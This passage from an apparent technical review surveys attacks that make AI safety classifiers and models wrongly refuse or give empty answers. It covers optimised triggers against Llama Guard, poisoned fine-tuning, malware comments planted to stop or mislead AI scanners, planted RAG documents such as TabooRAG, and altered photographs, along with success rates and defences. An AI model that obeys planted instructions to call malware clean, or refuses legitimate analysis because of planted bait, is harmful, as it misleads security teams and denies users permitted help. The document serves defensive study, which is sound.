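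The content of the probing messages is harder to disguise. Each round repeats the same 20 questions 30 times, with a slightly different fragment attached each time. The early fragments resemble the harmful request the search started from, so the first alarms look like real misuse, while later ones increasingly look like nonsense. An operator who groups similar messages from different accounts would have a good chance of noticing the probing, even without recognising any single message as an attack.

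The attack worked much less often on GPT-4o than on the other targets, with a success rate of at most 15.5%. Zhang and colleagues mention a similarly low rate for Google's Gemini but give no figures. They suggest that these models reason step by step before they answer and that meaningless fragments disturb the reasoning less.

Their data do not test this explanation. GPT-4o differs from GPT-3.5 in size, training and much else, and OpenAI did not release it as one of its reasoning models. The replacement words came from searches on other companies' models and may simply have worked poorly on GPT-4o. A proper test would run the same search on one model with its reasoning switched on and off. Until then, an operator shouldn't assume that a classifier that reasons is safe from provoked alarms.

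### Borrowing or building a similar model

An attacker can avoid most of those live messages by searching for a trigger on a surrogate, a model they can use freely, and sending only the finished trigger to the real target. This depends on the two models making the same mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues took triggers that they had found on Llama Guard 3 and tried them on four other models:

| Where they tried the triggers | Attack success rate |
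|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 65.8% |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 54.8% |
| Llama Guard | 27.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% |

They conclude that triggers carry over best between models with a similar design or similar training data. Llama Guard 2 fits this conclusion well, since it belongs to the same family and generation as Llama Guard 3. Vicuna fits less well, because it is a general chatbot, yet triggers worked on it more often than on the first Llama Guard. It was also the easiest model to trigger in the white-box tests, so some of its 54.8% may reflect general weakness. Altered photographs carry over even less reliably than text. Shi and colleagues found that photographs made for one guard model worked on another only 0.7 to 3.7% of the time.

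Models from different companies can share training data. In *EchoGram*, Schulz and Yeung (2025) of the security company HiddenLayer searched such data for short text sequences that appeared unevenly across the harmful and harmless examples. When they wrote harmless prompts around some of these sequences, an open-source prompt-injection detector flagged the prompts as malicious. The sequences could fit into natural-looking sentences, which makes them harder to spot than gibberish at the end of a prompt. Schulz and Yeung warn that someone could use such prompts to overwhelm a security team with false alarms.

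They demonstrate these false alarms on only one detector and give no success rate. They also expect that an attacker could reuse a sequence on several platforms, because many companies train their classifiers in similar ways. The Llama Guard 2 results make that plausible for closely related models, but the 0.7% on GPT-4o is a reason not to assume it for all models.

When no suitable model is available to download, an attacker can try to build one by copying the target. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, did this with ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. They sent prompts to each service and trained a small open model to imitate its reactions. After each round, they made new prompts from those on which the copy and the original disagreed most, to focus training on the copy's weak points. The fees came to less than $85. On multiple-choice questions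 about ethical values, the copies matched the originals at a rate above 0.92.

That figure makes the copies sound better than they were. A copy that answers ethical questions like the original does not necessarily block the same messages. On a set of jailbreak prompts, Llama Guard gave the copy of ChatGPT a toxicity score of 0.201 and the real ChatGPT 0.025, so the copy's answers were about eight times as toxic. Yao and colleagues were interested in getting harmful content through. They did not test whether a copy raises false alarms on the same harmless messages as the original, which an attacker would need it to do to find triggers with it. Their work shows that a rough copy is cheap to make, but it is still unknown whether one is good enough for provoking alarms.

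An attacker who downloads a surrogate model sends the target nothing until a trigger is ready to try, while one who builds a surrogate must first send the target many queries. Yao and colleagues started with 3,600 jailbreak prompts and 4,200 prompt injections, then kept adding new prompts close to the line between what the service allowed and what it blocked. They suggest that operators look for such patterns across a series of requests. Such a series is suspicious because an ordinary customer has little reason to send thousands of borderline messages.

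### Teaching a model to refuse

Someone who can influence a model's training can create a trigger instead of searching for one. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Zhang and colleagues poisoned this step with harmless questions paired with refusals. In the notation above, the template *t* stays the same and the safeguard changes from *f* to *f*′.

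In one version, 10 examples of refused questions led GPT-3.5 to refuse 57.4% of harmless requests and GPT-4o to refuse 2.3%. The second version used 20 examples, some of which began with a particular polite sentence. The model learned to refuse questions that came with that sentence and to answer the rest normally. When the sentence was present, GPT-3.5 refused 77.8% of harmless requests and GPT-4o refused 12.5%.

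The second version is harder to catch, but it takes more work because the attacker has to both poison the training data and get the sentence into the victim's requests. The sentence looks like an ordinary instruction, so nobody reading a blocked message would suspect it. Testing the model on normal questions wouldn't reveal the problem either. The best evidence is the training examples that answer harmless questions with refusals. An operator can look for these before training, but there are so few that the check would have to cover the whole set instead of a sample.

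An attacker in this position might be a dishonest employee, a company that fine-tunes models for others, or a stranger who offers a poisoned dataset for download. The same kind of poisoning is also possible from outside, because false user reports can end up in training data.

### Two defences that did more harm than the attack

Zhang and colleagues also tried two defences that other researchers had designed against jailbreaks. One makes random changes to a message before the classifier reads it, to try to break a fragile trigger. The other adds text that the defender has optimised to counteract the attacker's. Zhang's team tested both on white-box triggers placed after the question.

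The attack still succeeded at least 40% of the time. The classifiers also performed much worse on untampered messages, with detection rates below 30% and false positive rates above 10%.

In the earlier example, where 1,000 of a service's million daily messages are dangerous, a classifier with those rates would catch fewer than 300 of them instead of 950. It would also raise about 100,000 false alarms a day, twenty times as many as the attacker caused by sending 5,000 triggers.

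## Malware and web pages that make AI tools refuse

Outside the laboratory, people have found triggers with much less effort. In the known incidents of 2025 and 2026, they copied a string from a company's documentation or wrote a request that almost any chatbot would refuse. No reported case involved a search program.

Most of these attackers wanted to stop an AI tool that reads files for a security team. Such a tool extracts the text of a suspicious file, adds an analyst's question about what the file does, and sends both to a language model. The model may not distinguish the analyst's question from the attacker's text. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, a review of such malware for Cisco's security research group Talos, Fetterman (2026) identifies this as the weakness that attackers exploit.

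Attackers can plant two kinds of text in a file to stop an AI tool from identifying it as malware. Some plant an instruction to report that the file is harmless, which works if the model obeys. Others plant a forbidden request, which works if the model refuses it or a classifier blocks it. A defence against the first method may not prevent the second, because a model that never obeys planted instructions may still stop reading when it reaches a forbidden request.

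### FRUITSHELL's reassuring comment

The oldest malware in Fetterman's review is FRUITSHELL, a short script from early 2025 that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Its author put a two-line comment at the top telling AI tools that they needn't analyse the file because it only generated prime numbers, though the script contains no code that does this.

The comment only gives an instruction, so it isn't a trigger, but it shows how readily attackers copy such text. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four different sources. This isn't evidence that the comment worked, because adding two lines takes almost no effort and the people who copied them may never have checked.

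### A test string that stopped Claude

The best-documented trigger was a fixed string of characters, published by Anthropic, that reliably made a classifier stop Claude 4 and later models partway through an answer. When this happens, the developer's software receives the unfinished answer and a code that marks a refusal, but no message to show the user. The string let developers test, without writing a forbidden prompt, whether their software could handle such a stop.

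The string had the same effect when an outsider supplied it. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists places where someone could plant it, such as a form whose contents go into a prompt, a document in a RAG system, an error log or a chat that several people share. The attacker did not need to search for a trigger or know anything about the classifier. Anthropic had designed Claude to stop at exactly this string, so the classifier made no mistake. The weakness was that the test string worked no matter who put it in Claude's input.

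The blogger Aphyr, fed up with AI-generated spam, added the string to every page of a personal website to keep Claude away. When Aphyr then asked Claude about one of the pages, the chat stopped with a notice that the safety filters of Sonnet 4.5, a version of Claude, had flagged it. It is unclear whether the string reduced the spam, because Aphyr had only just added it and spammers could have used another company's model, which the string would not affect.

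The trigger was less dependable on web pages than Frichette's list might suggest. Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of fetching the current one, so Aphyr expected the string to take a few days to have an effect. Claude also ignored the string in ordinary paragraphs and reacted only when the page presented it as code. A trigger's effect can thus depend on how a tool turns a page into text, so an operator who pastes a trigger into the chat may get a different result from one who asks the tool to read a page containing it. Stored copies also slow cleanup, because a tool may keep reading the old version after someone has removed the trigger.

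A single planted copy of the string could block every later reply in a conversation. A language model doesn't retain earlier turns, so the application usually resends the whole conversation with each new message. Suppose a company uses Claude to draft replies to support tickets, and a customer writes the string in one of them, causing Claude to stop. If an employee adds a harmless note and tries again, the application resends the ticket's full history, including the string, and Claude stops again. This continues until someone deletes or rewrites the customer's message, or starts a new conversation without it. Anthropic recommended resetting the conversation after a refusal, but software that only retried the request would keep getting refusals.

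Frichette also describes a use of the string close to evasion. If a platform uses an AI system to check customers for rule violations, a customer could put the string in their own messages to stop the check before it reaches a verdict. Frichette cites a piece of malware as evidence that people used the string in real attacks.

By May 2026, Anthropic had changed Claude so that the string no longer made it stop. Until then, operators could protect themselves by deleting the string from all incoming text, which was easy because it never varied. One of Aphyr's readers complained that the blog post would prompt somebody to release a tool to delete the string. Another predicted that Anthropic would start accepting it only in a part of the request that developers control. That would be a sensible rule for any test signal, since outsiders can often write part of a message but can't normally change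 the developer's settings.

### The Hades packages

The spyware with the weapons passage, described earlier, relied on forbidden subjects, which no company can withdraw the way Anthropic could withdraw a string. It was part of Hades, a campaign against programmers in which attackers hid malware in packages, the ready-made components that programmers download from public libraries. The malware stole passwords and access keys, and could use them to publish more infected packages. StepSecurity, which sells protection for software development, dates the discovery to 8 June 2026, when an infected version of the machine-learning package ensmallen was found in PyPI, the main public library for Python. The security company Zscaler gives the same date for the planted text.

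Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* gives the most detailed account of the text's purpose. According to Socket, besides causing a refusal, the text might confuse the model or lead it to a verdict before it reads the malware.

According to StepSecurity, the comment instructed the model to ignore the code below, classify the package as verified and clean, and write a reassuring report. SC Media, following Socket, instead describes the weapons request. Both accounts may be accurate, because Socket mentions both fake system instructions and forbidden content, and different packages may have carried different versions. If one comment contained both, a model that followed the instructions would call the file clean and one that reacted to the forbidden content would refuse to analyse it, and either result could help the attacker.

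Neither Socket nor StepSecurity names a tool that failed. The only reported failure is in Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, which mentions a user of the social network X who asked Anthropic's Fable to scan the file and got a "Chat paused" notice. The article calls this "by no means scientific". Fable was also an unusually sensitive model to test, given how easily its filter was triggered at launch. A scanner that used another model, or safeguards adjusted for malware analysis, might have completed the scan.

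Tom's Hardware also suggests that a chatbot might tell a developer that an infected package is safe. The X user's experience doesn't support that, because a paused chat gives no verdict. A refusal doesn't show that a package is safe, so the danger arises when software around the model treats a missing warning as approval.

Socket reports that its own AI scanner correctly analysed one of the malicious packages. But that package contained only a small program that looked for the main malware elsewhere on the computer. It didn't include the file with the planted comment, so the result doesn't show how the scanner handles the comment. A reader of Schneier on Security asked whether the scanner had read past the forbidden content, and Socket doesn't answer that in its report.

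Socket says several older methods kept working, including searches for known patterns, checks for suspiciously random data and analysis of the code's structure. These methods don't interpret comments as requests, so the comments don't trigger refusals. But the attackers had also made some of the older methods harder to use. In several packages, they moved the code that starts the malware into a compiled file, where a reviewer who read only the Python source would miss it. According to Tom's Hardware, the malware could also delete itself if it detected that it was running in an isolated test environment. A security team whose AI tool stops at the comment should therefore use more than one other method.

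### GuardBreaker

In August 2026, the security company ESET reported a similar comment in an attack on a target in Ukraine. It attributes the attack to UAC-0099, a group aligned with Russia. According to ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026), the group sent a script to download MATCHBOIL, which it uses to install other malware. The script contained a comment with a request for guidance on building a nuclear weapon. ESET concludes that this technique, which it named GuardBreaker, was aimed at AI scanners.

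There is no public evidence that the comment worked. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) notes that public reports identify no model or security product that it defeated. These reports are evidence only of what the attackers intended.

ESET also takes the comment as a sign that UAC-0099 expected its target's defences to include AI. In other recent attacks, the group had checked whether well-known analysis programs were running on a victim's computer, so it does pay attention to whether its malware is being analysed. But adding a comment takes so little effort that the group could have done it without knowing anything about this target. The comment is better evidence that attackers now think this technique is worth trying than that any particular organisation uses AI in its defences.

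ESET classifies GuardBreaker as a simple form of prompt injection, because the attacker's text reaches the model through a file. The term is accurate but can mislead defenders, who usually test for injection by checking whether a model obeys the planted text. A model that refused to discuss nuclear weapons would pass that test without examining the malware.

Clearly separating the file from the analyst's question would help if the refusals come from the model's own training, because the model could then recognise the weapons request as part of the evidence. It might not help if they come from a separate classifier. A classifier that gives a high score to any input containing such a request will block the analysis before the model can use the separation. An operator has to find out which of the two is stopping the tool before trying to fix it.

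ESET describes related tricks that need no forbidden content. One JavaScript package contained a flattering phrase repeated tens of thousands of times, apparently so that a model would reach its limit on how much text it could read before it got to the malware. ESET also expects that attackers could cause delays by steering AI tools towards actions that require human approval. The comment in GuardBreaker could also cause delays if a security team sent every refused file to a person, but this would draw that person's attention to the malware.

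### A fingerprinting script full of forbidden text

A report from October 2026 gives better evidence that planted text can stop current models. *Why Is This Fingerprinting Script Creating Bioweapons?* (veritas, 2026) describes a search of 10,000 websites for browser fingerprinting scripts, which websites use to recognise a browser by small differences in how it draws shapes and text. One script was scrambled, as fingerprinting scripts often are, and contained functions named after lethal doses of poison and medicine. veritas suspected that the names were there to stop AI tools from unscrambling the code.

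To test this, veritas asked OpenAI's model Astra to make the code readable and explained that the names were probably a deliberate distraction. Astra refused, citing safety risks around biological research. A second attempt with a setting called Daybreak Blue was also blocked. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, made the code readable when given the same prompt.

The script also contained a passage of invisible characters, which veritas decoded into a fake system prompt asking for help with several kinds of serious harm, from cyberattacks on hospitals to biological weapons. The prompt also mentioned the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, a reference that veritas thinks was meant to stop Chinese models. Further on, commands for the computer to run contained text about self-harm and more references to subjects censored in China.

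The range of subjects suggests that the attackers didn't know which model would read the script and tried to set off as many safeguards as possible. GLM-5.3 completed the task despite the references aimed at Chinese models. Companies forbid different things, and a model's filters may also depend on who runs it. An attacker who wants to stop every model has to keep adding subjects, which makes the text longer and easier to notice.

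Some of the commands may be bait. They run only if a particular setting is on, and they open files that often hold passwords but do nothing with the contents. They also try to download a program from an address reserved for private networks, which a computer elsewhere on the internet couldn't reach. An AI tool might well take this for data theft and refuse to help with the script. This is an interpretation of the code, and veritas says only that the script seems to run malicious commands under certain conditions.

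These informal tests, by one person on one script, don't establish how often Astra would refuse, or whether it reacted to the function names, the invisible passage or the commands. To find out, someone would have to remove one element at a time and repeat the request many times. But unlike the Hades and GuardBreaker reports, the tests include an analyst with a legitimate purpose who explained the trick and still got no help. The explanation may have had little effect because the model couldn't verify it, and someone seeking forbidden information could have told the same story.

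For an individual analyst, switching to another model is a reasonable second step after a refusal, but a model with weaker safeguards isn't necessarily better at analyzing malware. It might be less likely to refuse and more likely to obey an instruction to call the file clean, so a security team should test for both behaviors before adopting it as a backup.

### How often planted text works

Fetterman's review is the only broad measurement so far. It covers 84 samples from four malware families, which Talos collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The most effective techniques changed the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs.

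The 35% counts outcomes in the attacker's favour, so it isn't a refusal rate. FRUITSHELL's comment, which belongs to one of the four families, merely gives an instruction, and its success could mean that the AI falsely reports a file as harmless. The figure also applies only to the best techniques. It therefore doesn't show that a comment like GuardBreaker's stops a third of AI scanners.

The figure is still a rough guide to how well text from real malware works. It is far below the 98.8% that Zhang and colleagues reached against Llama Guard 3 with triggers optimised for that classifier. The two experiments measured different things, since Zhang's team counted blocked questions, but one would expect a gap that wide when attackers write a passage once and send it to tools they have never seen.

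How much a 35% success rate matters depends on how many tools examine the same file. If an organisation relies on one AI scanner, a one-in-three chance of steering it gives an attacker good reason to add the text. A malicious package in a public library faces many scanners, and one correct report may be enough to get it removed. If three tools each had an independent 35% chance of failing, all three would fail about 4% of the time. The true figure would probably be higher, because real tools aren't fully independent and several may use the same underlying model. A security team therefore gains more from adding a different kind of check than from buying another scanner built on the same model.

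The number of samples doesn't show how common the technique is. Talos found 84 in 19 months, or between four and five a month, but it was searching for this kind of text and may have missed others. The review also doesn't compare the total with all the malware that appeared in those months.

### Searching for the text

Fetterman is more optimistic and concludes that defenders can always detect this technique. A language model can react only to text it receives, so the attacker has to leave the text in plain form. Talos already treats language addressed to AI tools as a warning sign and searches for it to find new malware.

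In the simplest cases, the planted text can backfire by making malware easier to spot. Anyone searching for FRUITSHELL's comment would also find the nine scripts that copied it exactly. A request for a nuclear weapon has no obvious place in a script that downloads a file, and an ordinary search program can flag it without any risk of refusing to continue. The attacker gains only if the AI tool reads the file first and nothing else examines it.

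The passage in the fingerprinting script is written in invisible characters, so a person who opened the file would not see it, and a search for ordinary words would miss it too. A program can still detect long runs of invisible characters, which are rare in normal code, or convert them to ordinary letters before searching, but only if the defender has thought to check for them.

A search for planted text should cover everything the model will read. In a June 2026 comment on Schneier on Security, a reader, Clive Robinson, pointed out that an attacker doesn't need code comments, because an AI tool also reads variable names, which don't affect how a program runs. The fingerprinting script used function names in the same way. Removing comments before the analysis would have defeated the planted text in Hades and GuardBreaker but would have left the script's function names in place.

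A tool could also replace every name in the code with a neutral label before sending it to the model. This would lose little in scrambled code, where most names are already meaningless. Text inside commands is harder to remove because it may contain web addresses and file names that an analyst needs. The tool should keep the original file because the planted text is also evidence.

Finding forbidden words is also easier than deciding whether they belong where they appear. Hades infected real bioinformatics packages, whose legitimate code and documentation deal with genes and disease, so a search for biological terms would flag the uninfected versions too. Security researchers quote planted text in their reports, and developers store forbidden requests in files for testing their own classifiers. Frichette's warning about the Anthropic string printed the string in full, which could have stopped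 Claude from reading the warning.

Suppose a library receives 100,000 new releases a day, of which 10 contain planted text. A search that finds all 10 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will produce 110 alarms, about 9% of them real. That is acceptable if each alarm leads to another automatic check, but if each one blocks a release, the search will stop 100 innocent developers a day from publishing their work. An attacker could also block more developers by getting a forbidden sentence into their projects.

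## Experiments with trigger content planted in documents and images

Malware authors who plant a trigger in a file seldom learn how often it works. Researchers have tested the same method in the laboratory, where they can count the harmless requests that go unanswered, using web-style documents and everyday photographs. The attacker only has to publish the document or photograph. The victim's own system then fetches the document, or the victim uploads the photograph.

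### How a planted document reaches someone else's question

In a RAG system, a program called a retriever first picks the documents, often five, that are closest in meaning to a user's question. A language model then writes an answer based on the question and those documents. If the collection includes reviews, forum posts, wiki pages or customer feedback, an outsider can add a document that the retriever passes to the model.

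Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, showed that a single planted document could stop a system from answering a chosen question. They called the attack jamming and the planted text a blocker document. It might appeal to a business owner who wants to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries, a person with a criminal record, or an employee whom customers have complained about. A refusal would help these people more than a false answer, because readers can check a false answer against the facts, while language models decline so many questions that one more refusal looks ordinary.

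A blocker document works only if the retriever selects it and the model then refuses to answer, even though the other documents may contain the answer. The retriever selected over 97% of the documents that repeated the question. To produce the refusal, Shafran and colleagues wrote a program that changed the rest of the text piece by piece and kept whichever version moved the system's reply closest to a refusal. The attacker had to query the real system after every change, which gives an operator a good chance to notice the attack.

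They also found that models with higher scores on existing safety tests tended to be easier to jam. This is to be expected, because the attack relies partly on a model's readiness to refuse.

### Older triggers that newer models mostly ignore

Li and colleagues, whose planted documents appeared in the first section as an example of a misjudged situation, tested several such attacks on nine language models. They used 200 questions from each of three public collections. Natural Questions consists of questions people typed into Google, MS-MARCO has many practical and medical searches, and HotpotQA has questions that require combining facts from several documents.

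One of the attacks was MutedRAG, which Suo and colleagues published in 2025. It needs no search program because the planted document contains an openly harmful request, much like the weapons passages in malware. Another was WDoS, which Liang and colleagues published the same year. It adds a false safety warning and tells the model to refuse. The table gives the success rates of these two attacks and TabooRAG, which Li and colleagues designed, on Natural Questions for the oldest model and one of the newest. The last column gives the rates when Meta's Prompt-Guard, a small classifier for prompt injection, screened each new document before it entered the collection.

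| Attack | Llama-3-8B | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2, uploads screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | 63.7% | 21.5% | 5.0% |
| MutedRAG | 74.8% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| WDoS | 40.8% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| TabooRAG | 61.6% | 76.3% | 73.1% |

MutedRAG's sharp drop in success on newer models suggests that they can usually distinguish a harmful request in a fetched document from the user's own. That is good news for anyone whose AI tool reads files from strangers, but the experiment tested only the models' own refusals, not separate classifiers.

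The 25.0% figure understates the strength of WDoS because the retriever picked its document for only 36% of the questions. GPT-5.2 did not answer roughly two-thirds of the questions where it received the false warning. On HotpotQA, where the retriever always picked the document, WDoS blocked 87.7% of questions on GPT-5.2 and up to 99% on other models. Newer models may ignore a crude instruction but still follow one that looks like a safety notice. Prompt-Guard detects such instructions well, and screening reduced the share of HotpotQA questions that WDoS blocked to 7.2% or less on every model.

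A document can also cause refusals without giving any instruction. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) paired harmless questions with mixtures of harmless and harmful documents. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the questions, most often on chemistry, and refused more as the number of harmful documents grew. Qwen1.5-7B refused only 4.7%. Nobody had designed these documents to cause refusals, so a collection that contains dangerous material can cause them by accident.

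Maskey and colleagues also tried to reduce wrongful refusals. They compared the model's internal activity when it answered with its activity when it wrongly refused, then pushed its activity towards the answering pattern while it wrote. Refusals of harmless questions fell from 53.4% to 4.3% on the Llama model. Only operators who can change a model's internal activity can use this method, and the results include no figures on whether the altered model still refused harmful questions. The researchers doubt that the method would work against documents written to defeat it.

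### A document that makes the question look dangerous

TabooRAG's planted documents make a harmless question seem wrong or dangerous to answer. In an example from Li and colleagues, the user asks who somebody is, and the planted document is a made-up record of a court order protecting that person's identity. If the model treats the record as real, it has a sensible reason to refuse, so the attacker doesn't need to instruct it to.

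In TabooRAG, a language model writes the document, and the attacker tests it on a surrogate RAG system before planting it. This took an average of 9 calls to language models per question, compared with 3,913 for jamming. The more important difference for a defender is that jamming sends its queries to the real system, while TabooRAG sends them only to the surrogate.

Without screening, TabooRAG had the highest attack success rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of model and question collection. When Prompt-Guard screened uploads, TabooRAG had the highest rate in all 27. Its mean rate after screening was 62.1%, compared with 37.1% for the strongest competing attack in each combination, even though one of the competing attacks used five planted documents per question. TabooRAG's highest rate was 94.5%, on GPT-5.2 with HotpotQA questions and no screening, and screening reduced that to 76.0%.

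The 94.5% rate appears to be based on only about 60 of the 200 HotpotQA questions, judging by the rates Li and colleagues give with and without exclusions. They properly left out questions that a model couldn't answer even without an attack, and GPT-5.2 failed many of them. The average over 27 combinations is a more reliable guide. GPT-5.2 is also no longer OpenAI's newest model, though nothing in the results suggests that newer models resist this attack the way they resist older attacks.

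GPT-5.2, used as a judge, rated 84.7% of the questions as far from any risky subject, so the attack doesn't depend on questions that a model is already inclined to refuse. It also doesn't depend on pushing better documents out of the prompt. When Li and colleagues added every document known to contain the answer to a Natural Questions item, the rate on GPT-5.2 was 77.8%, slightly higher than before.

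Models answered many of the blocked questions with "I don't know", which the prompt told them to say if they couldn't find an answer. The researchers repeated 212 of these requests without that instruction, and the model openly refused 206 of them. An operator who searches the logs for the wording of refusals would therefore miss blocked questions that look like ordinary gaps in the collection.

A more safety-focused prompt can make the problem worse. With one, the rate rose from 61.6% to 81.0% on Llama-3-8B and from 64.4% to 74.8% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The rate fell on some other models, including Qwen3-32B, so an operator would have to test the effect on the model in use.

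All these figures come from tests in which the researchers themselves added the document to a copy of a public test collection. On the open web, an attacker would also have to get a page indexed and ranked, and would need a separate document for each question. The method suits someone who wants to suppress answers to a few predictable questions about a person, product or event, but it would be a laborious way to shut down a whole service.

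### How the tested defences did

Li and colleagues tried six defences against TabooRAG with GPT-5.2 as the target. The table gives the attack success rate that remained.

| Defence | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% |
| Rewording the question before retrieval | 74.1% | 43.8% | 95.4% |
| Prompt-Guard on all retrieved documents | 76.9% | 71.2% | 83.1% |
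| Removing documents that don't fit the question | 71.3% | 66.7% | 78.5% |
| Second check on refusals | 75.9% | 66.0% | 93.8% |
| Screening uploads for plausibility | 75.0% | 64.7% | 92.3% |
| Screening uploads with a fake-news classifier | 53.7% | 67.3% | 76.9% |

The second check on refusals lowered the rate by only 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points. After each refusal, a verifier received the question, all the retrieved documents and the reply, and rejected the refusal if the documents didn't support it. The check had little effect because the attacker had planted a document that did support the refusal, so the verifier was correct to accept it.

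The verifier was GPT-5.2, the same model that had written the planted documents and had just refused. A different model might have caught more of them, but it would still have had to judge the same convincing documents without information about who had uploaded them or when.

Rewording the question helps if it stops the retriever from picking the planted document, which it often did on MS-MARCO but hardly ever did elsewhere. Filters that act after retrieval can backfire by removing harmless documents and leaving the planted one, so the model has less evidence for an answer. That may be why the rate rose slightly on two collections when Prompt-Guard checked every retrieved document.

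The fake-news classifier had the best average, but it would also exclude some harmless documents, which the table doesn't show. Li and colleagues set its threshold so that about 95% of clean passages would pass. In a collection of a million harmless documents, that would exclude about 50,000. The classifier had almost no effect on MS-MARCO, perhaps because documents written for practical questions don't resemble news.

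Filters based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts each next word, didn't work at all against TabooRAG. A language model wrote TabooRAG's documents in a normal style, so their perplexity overlaps with that of normal documents. Jamming documents are easy to find this way because their perplexity is very high.

When the researchers left out the invented specifics that made the documents credible, such as named files, events and dates, the share that passed the plausibility screen fell from 96.3% to 14.8%. Attackers who want to pass such a screen therefore have to include details that someone can check. An operator could check a court order with the court, for example, or a product recall with the regulator that publishes recalls. None of the six defences looked up a claim at its supposed source. Doing so for every upload would be expensive, but an operator could reserve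 it for documents that repeatedly appear when the system refuses to answer.

### Answers that are empty without being refusals

An attacker can also make a system give useless answers that contain no refusal. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, call this a soft failure. In their example, a user asks about the origin of the song "Hotel California". The reply is fluent, but it cites conflicting accounts because of a planted document and never commits to an answer.

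A soft failure isn't strictly a provoked alarm, because no classifier has raised one. It still belongs with provoked alarms because it exploits the same weakness, a model's trained caution, and because defences that count alarms miss it. When the researchers ran a standard refusal detector on the replies, it found almost no refusals.

A language model measured how empty the replies were by scoring each one from 1 to 5 for usefulness. A score from 2.0 to 3.5 counted as a soft failure, and anything lower as an outright failure. The test used only questions that the system had answered well before the attack. The attack produced soft failures on more than 79% of questions and outright failures on less than 15%, across three question collections and three older open models.

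The measured rate of soft failures depends partly on the judging model, and ranged from 81% to 91% across four judges on the same set of attacked questions. A soft failure may still contain the right answer. In one case, the reply to a question about where a film takes place mentioned the correct lake, but among invented alternatives. A persistent reader might recover the answer, so these rates aren't directly comparable with rates of refusals that give the reader nothing.

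Some newer models did better. On HotpotQA questions, the rate was 41.3% for Qwen3-4B and 78.9% for Llama-3-8B. Both models are small, so these results are weak evidence about the large models that commercial services use.

Defences that check facts had mixed results. Self-RAG, a model trained to criticise its own use of documents, reduced soft failures on Natural Questions from 90.9% to 66.7%, but outright failures rose from zero to 9.4%. Chain-of-Verification, which checks an answer through follow-up questions, reduced soft failures to 61.6%. With citation checking, the soft failure rate was still 85.5%, which makes sense because the evasive reply cites its source accurately. All three methods look for unsupported claims, and an evasive reply makes almost no claims to check.

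An operator can still detect the damage by regularly asking the model a set of questions with known answers. This would reveal a drop in useful answers whether the model refuses, replies "I don't know" or talks around the subject. The test covers only the questions in the set, so it suits a company that knows which topics somebody might want to suppress.

### Photographs that look dangerous only to the classifier

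The altered photographs that Shi and colleagues tested are a case of misread content, unlike the planted documents. In their scenario, a competitor of an image-editing or question-answering service posts altered pictures of landscapes or pets on image-sharing sites. When people download the pictures and use them in requests to the service, its guard model blocks the requests.

The attacker can't know what a user will type alongside the picture. An earlier method, which tuned each picture to a list of sample requests, triggered Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision 96.5% of the time with those requests but only 68.7% with new ones. Shi and colleagues instead adjusted the pixels until the guard model's vision encoder, which converts images into numbers, produced numbers similar to those for a varied set of truly unsafe images. Their pictures triggered the model 82.8% of the time with new requests in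 the same test.

Across four guard models, attacks with full access succeeded between 75.6% and 85.9% of the time. The altered pictures usually triggered a warning even without accompanying text, while the unaltered ones almost never had. This confirms that the fault was in how the model read the image.

The attacker could also choose the category under which a harmless photograph was flagged. When the researchers imitated only unsafe images of one category, such as violent crime or sex-related crime, the photographs were flagged under that category in 77% to 81% of cases. This matters when a service responds differently to different categories. It might only block a picture labelled as violent but suspend an account over one labelled as a sex crime, and the user would not know why.

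Many services compress or resize pictures before checking them, which might be expected to destroy such small changes. It helped only somewhat. In a test on Llama Guard 3 Vision with more lightly altered pictures, the success rate fell as follows:

| Processing before the check | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 78.4% |
| JPEG compression | 71.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 67.0% |
| Average smoothing | 61.4% |

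Even the best of these left more than three-fifths of the attack working. Blurring could also hide details that the classifier needs to recognise real danger, and Shi and colleagues don't report how it affects the detection rate. They also didn't test an attacker who knows about the processing and prepares for it. An operator can reasonably keep compression that is already in place, but shouldn't rely on it as a defence.

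### Which triggers work on other models

The altered photographs work on other guard models less than 4% of the time, as the section on probing noted. Shi and colleagues attribute this to differences between vision encoders, since a change that moves an image towards "unsafe" in one encoder's output has little effect in another's. They regard the low transfer rate as convenient for a competitor who doesn't want to block its own customers. But it is also the attack's main weakness, because the attacker has to know which guard model the target uses and have a copy of it.

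TabooRAG's documents transferred between models far better. Li and colleagues prepared documents on each of the nine models and tested them on the other eight with Natural Questions. The attack success rate ranged from 42.3% to 85.2%. Documents prepared on Llama-3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, blocked 83.3% of questions on GPT-5.2.

The likely reason is that AI companies train their models to refuse requests over much the same concerns, such as physical danger, discrimination and breaking the law. A document that gives one model a good reason to refuse therefore gives the others one too. The gibberish strings that Zhang, Xiong and Mao found on Llama Guard 3 didn't express any such concern, and they almost never worked on GPT-4o.

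Li and colleagues also found that the models failed on the same questions more often than chance would explain. Given one question that blocked a model and one that didn't, they could use results from other companies' models to tell which was which about 80% of the time. A program that used only the words in the question and document did no better than guessing, so a list of suspicious words would be unlikely to catch these documents.

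Soft failures also transferred to other models, though less evenly. Documents that Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues prepared on Llama-2-7B caused soft failures on 71% of questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% with Claude 3.5 Haiku. *From Shield to Target*, a 2026 study of planted text that slows guard models without causing false alarms, also found that text prepared on one open model worked on eight others.

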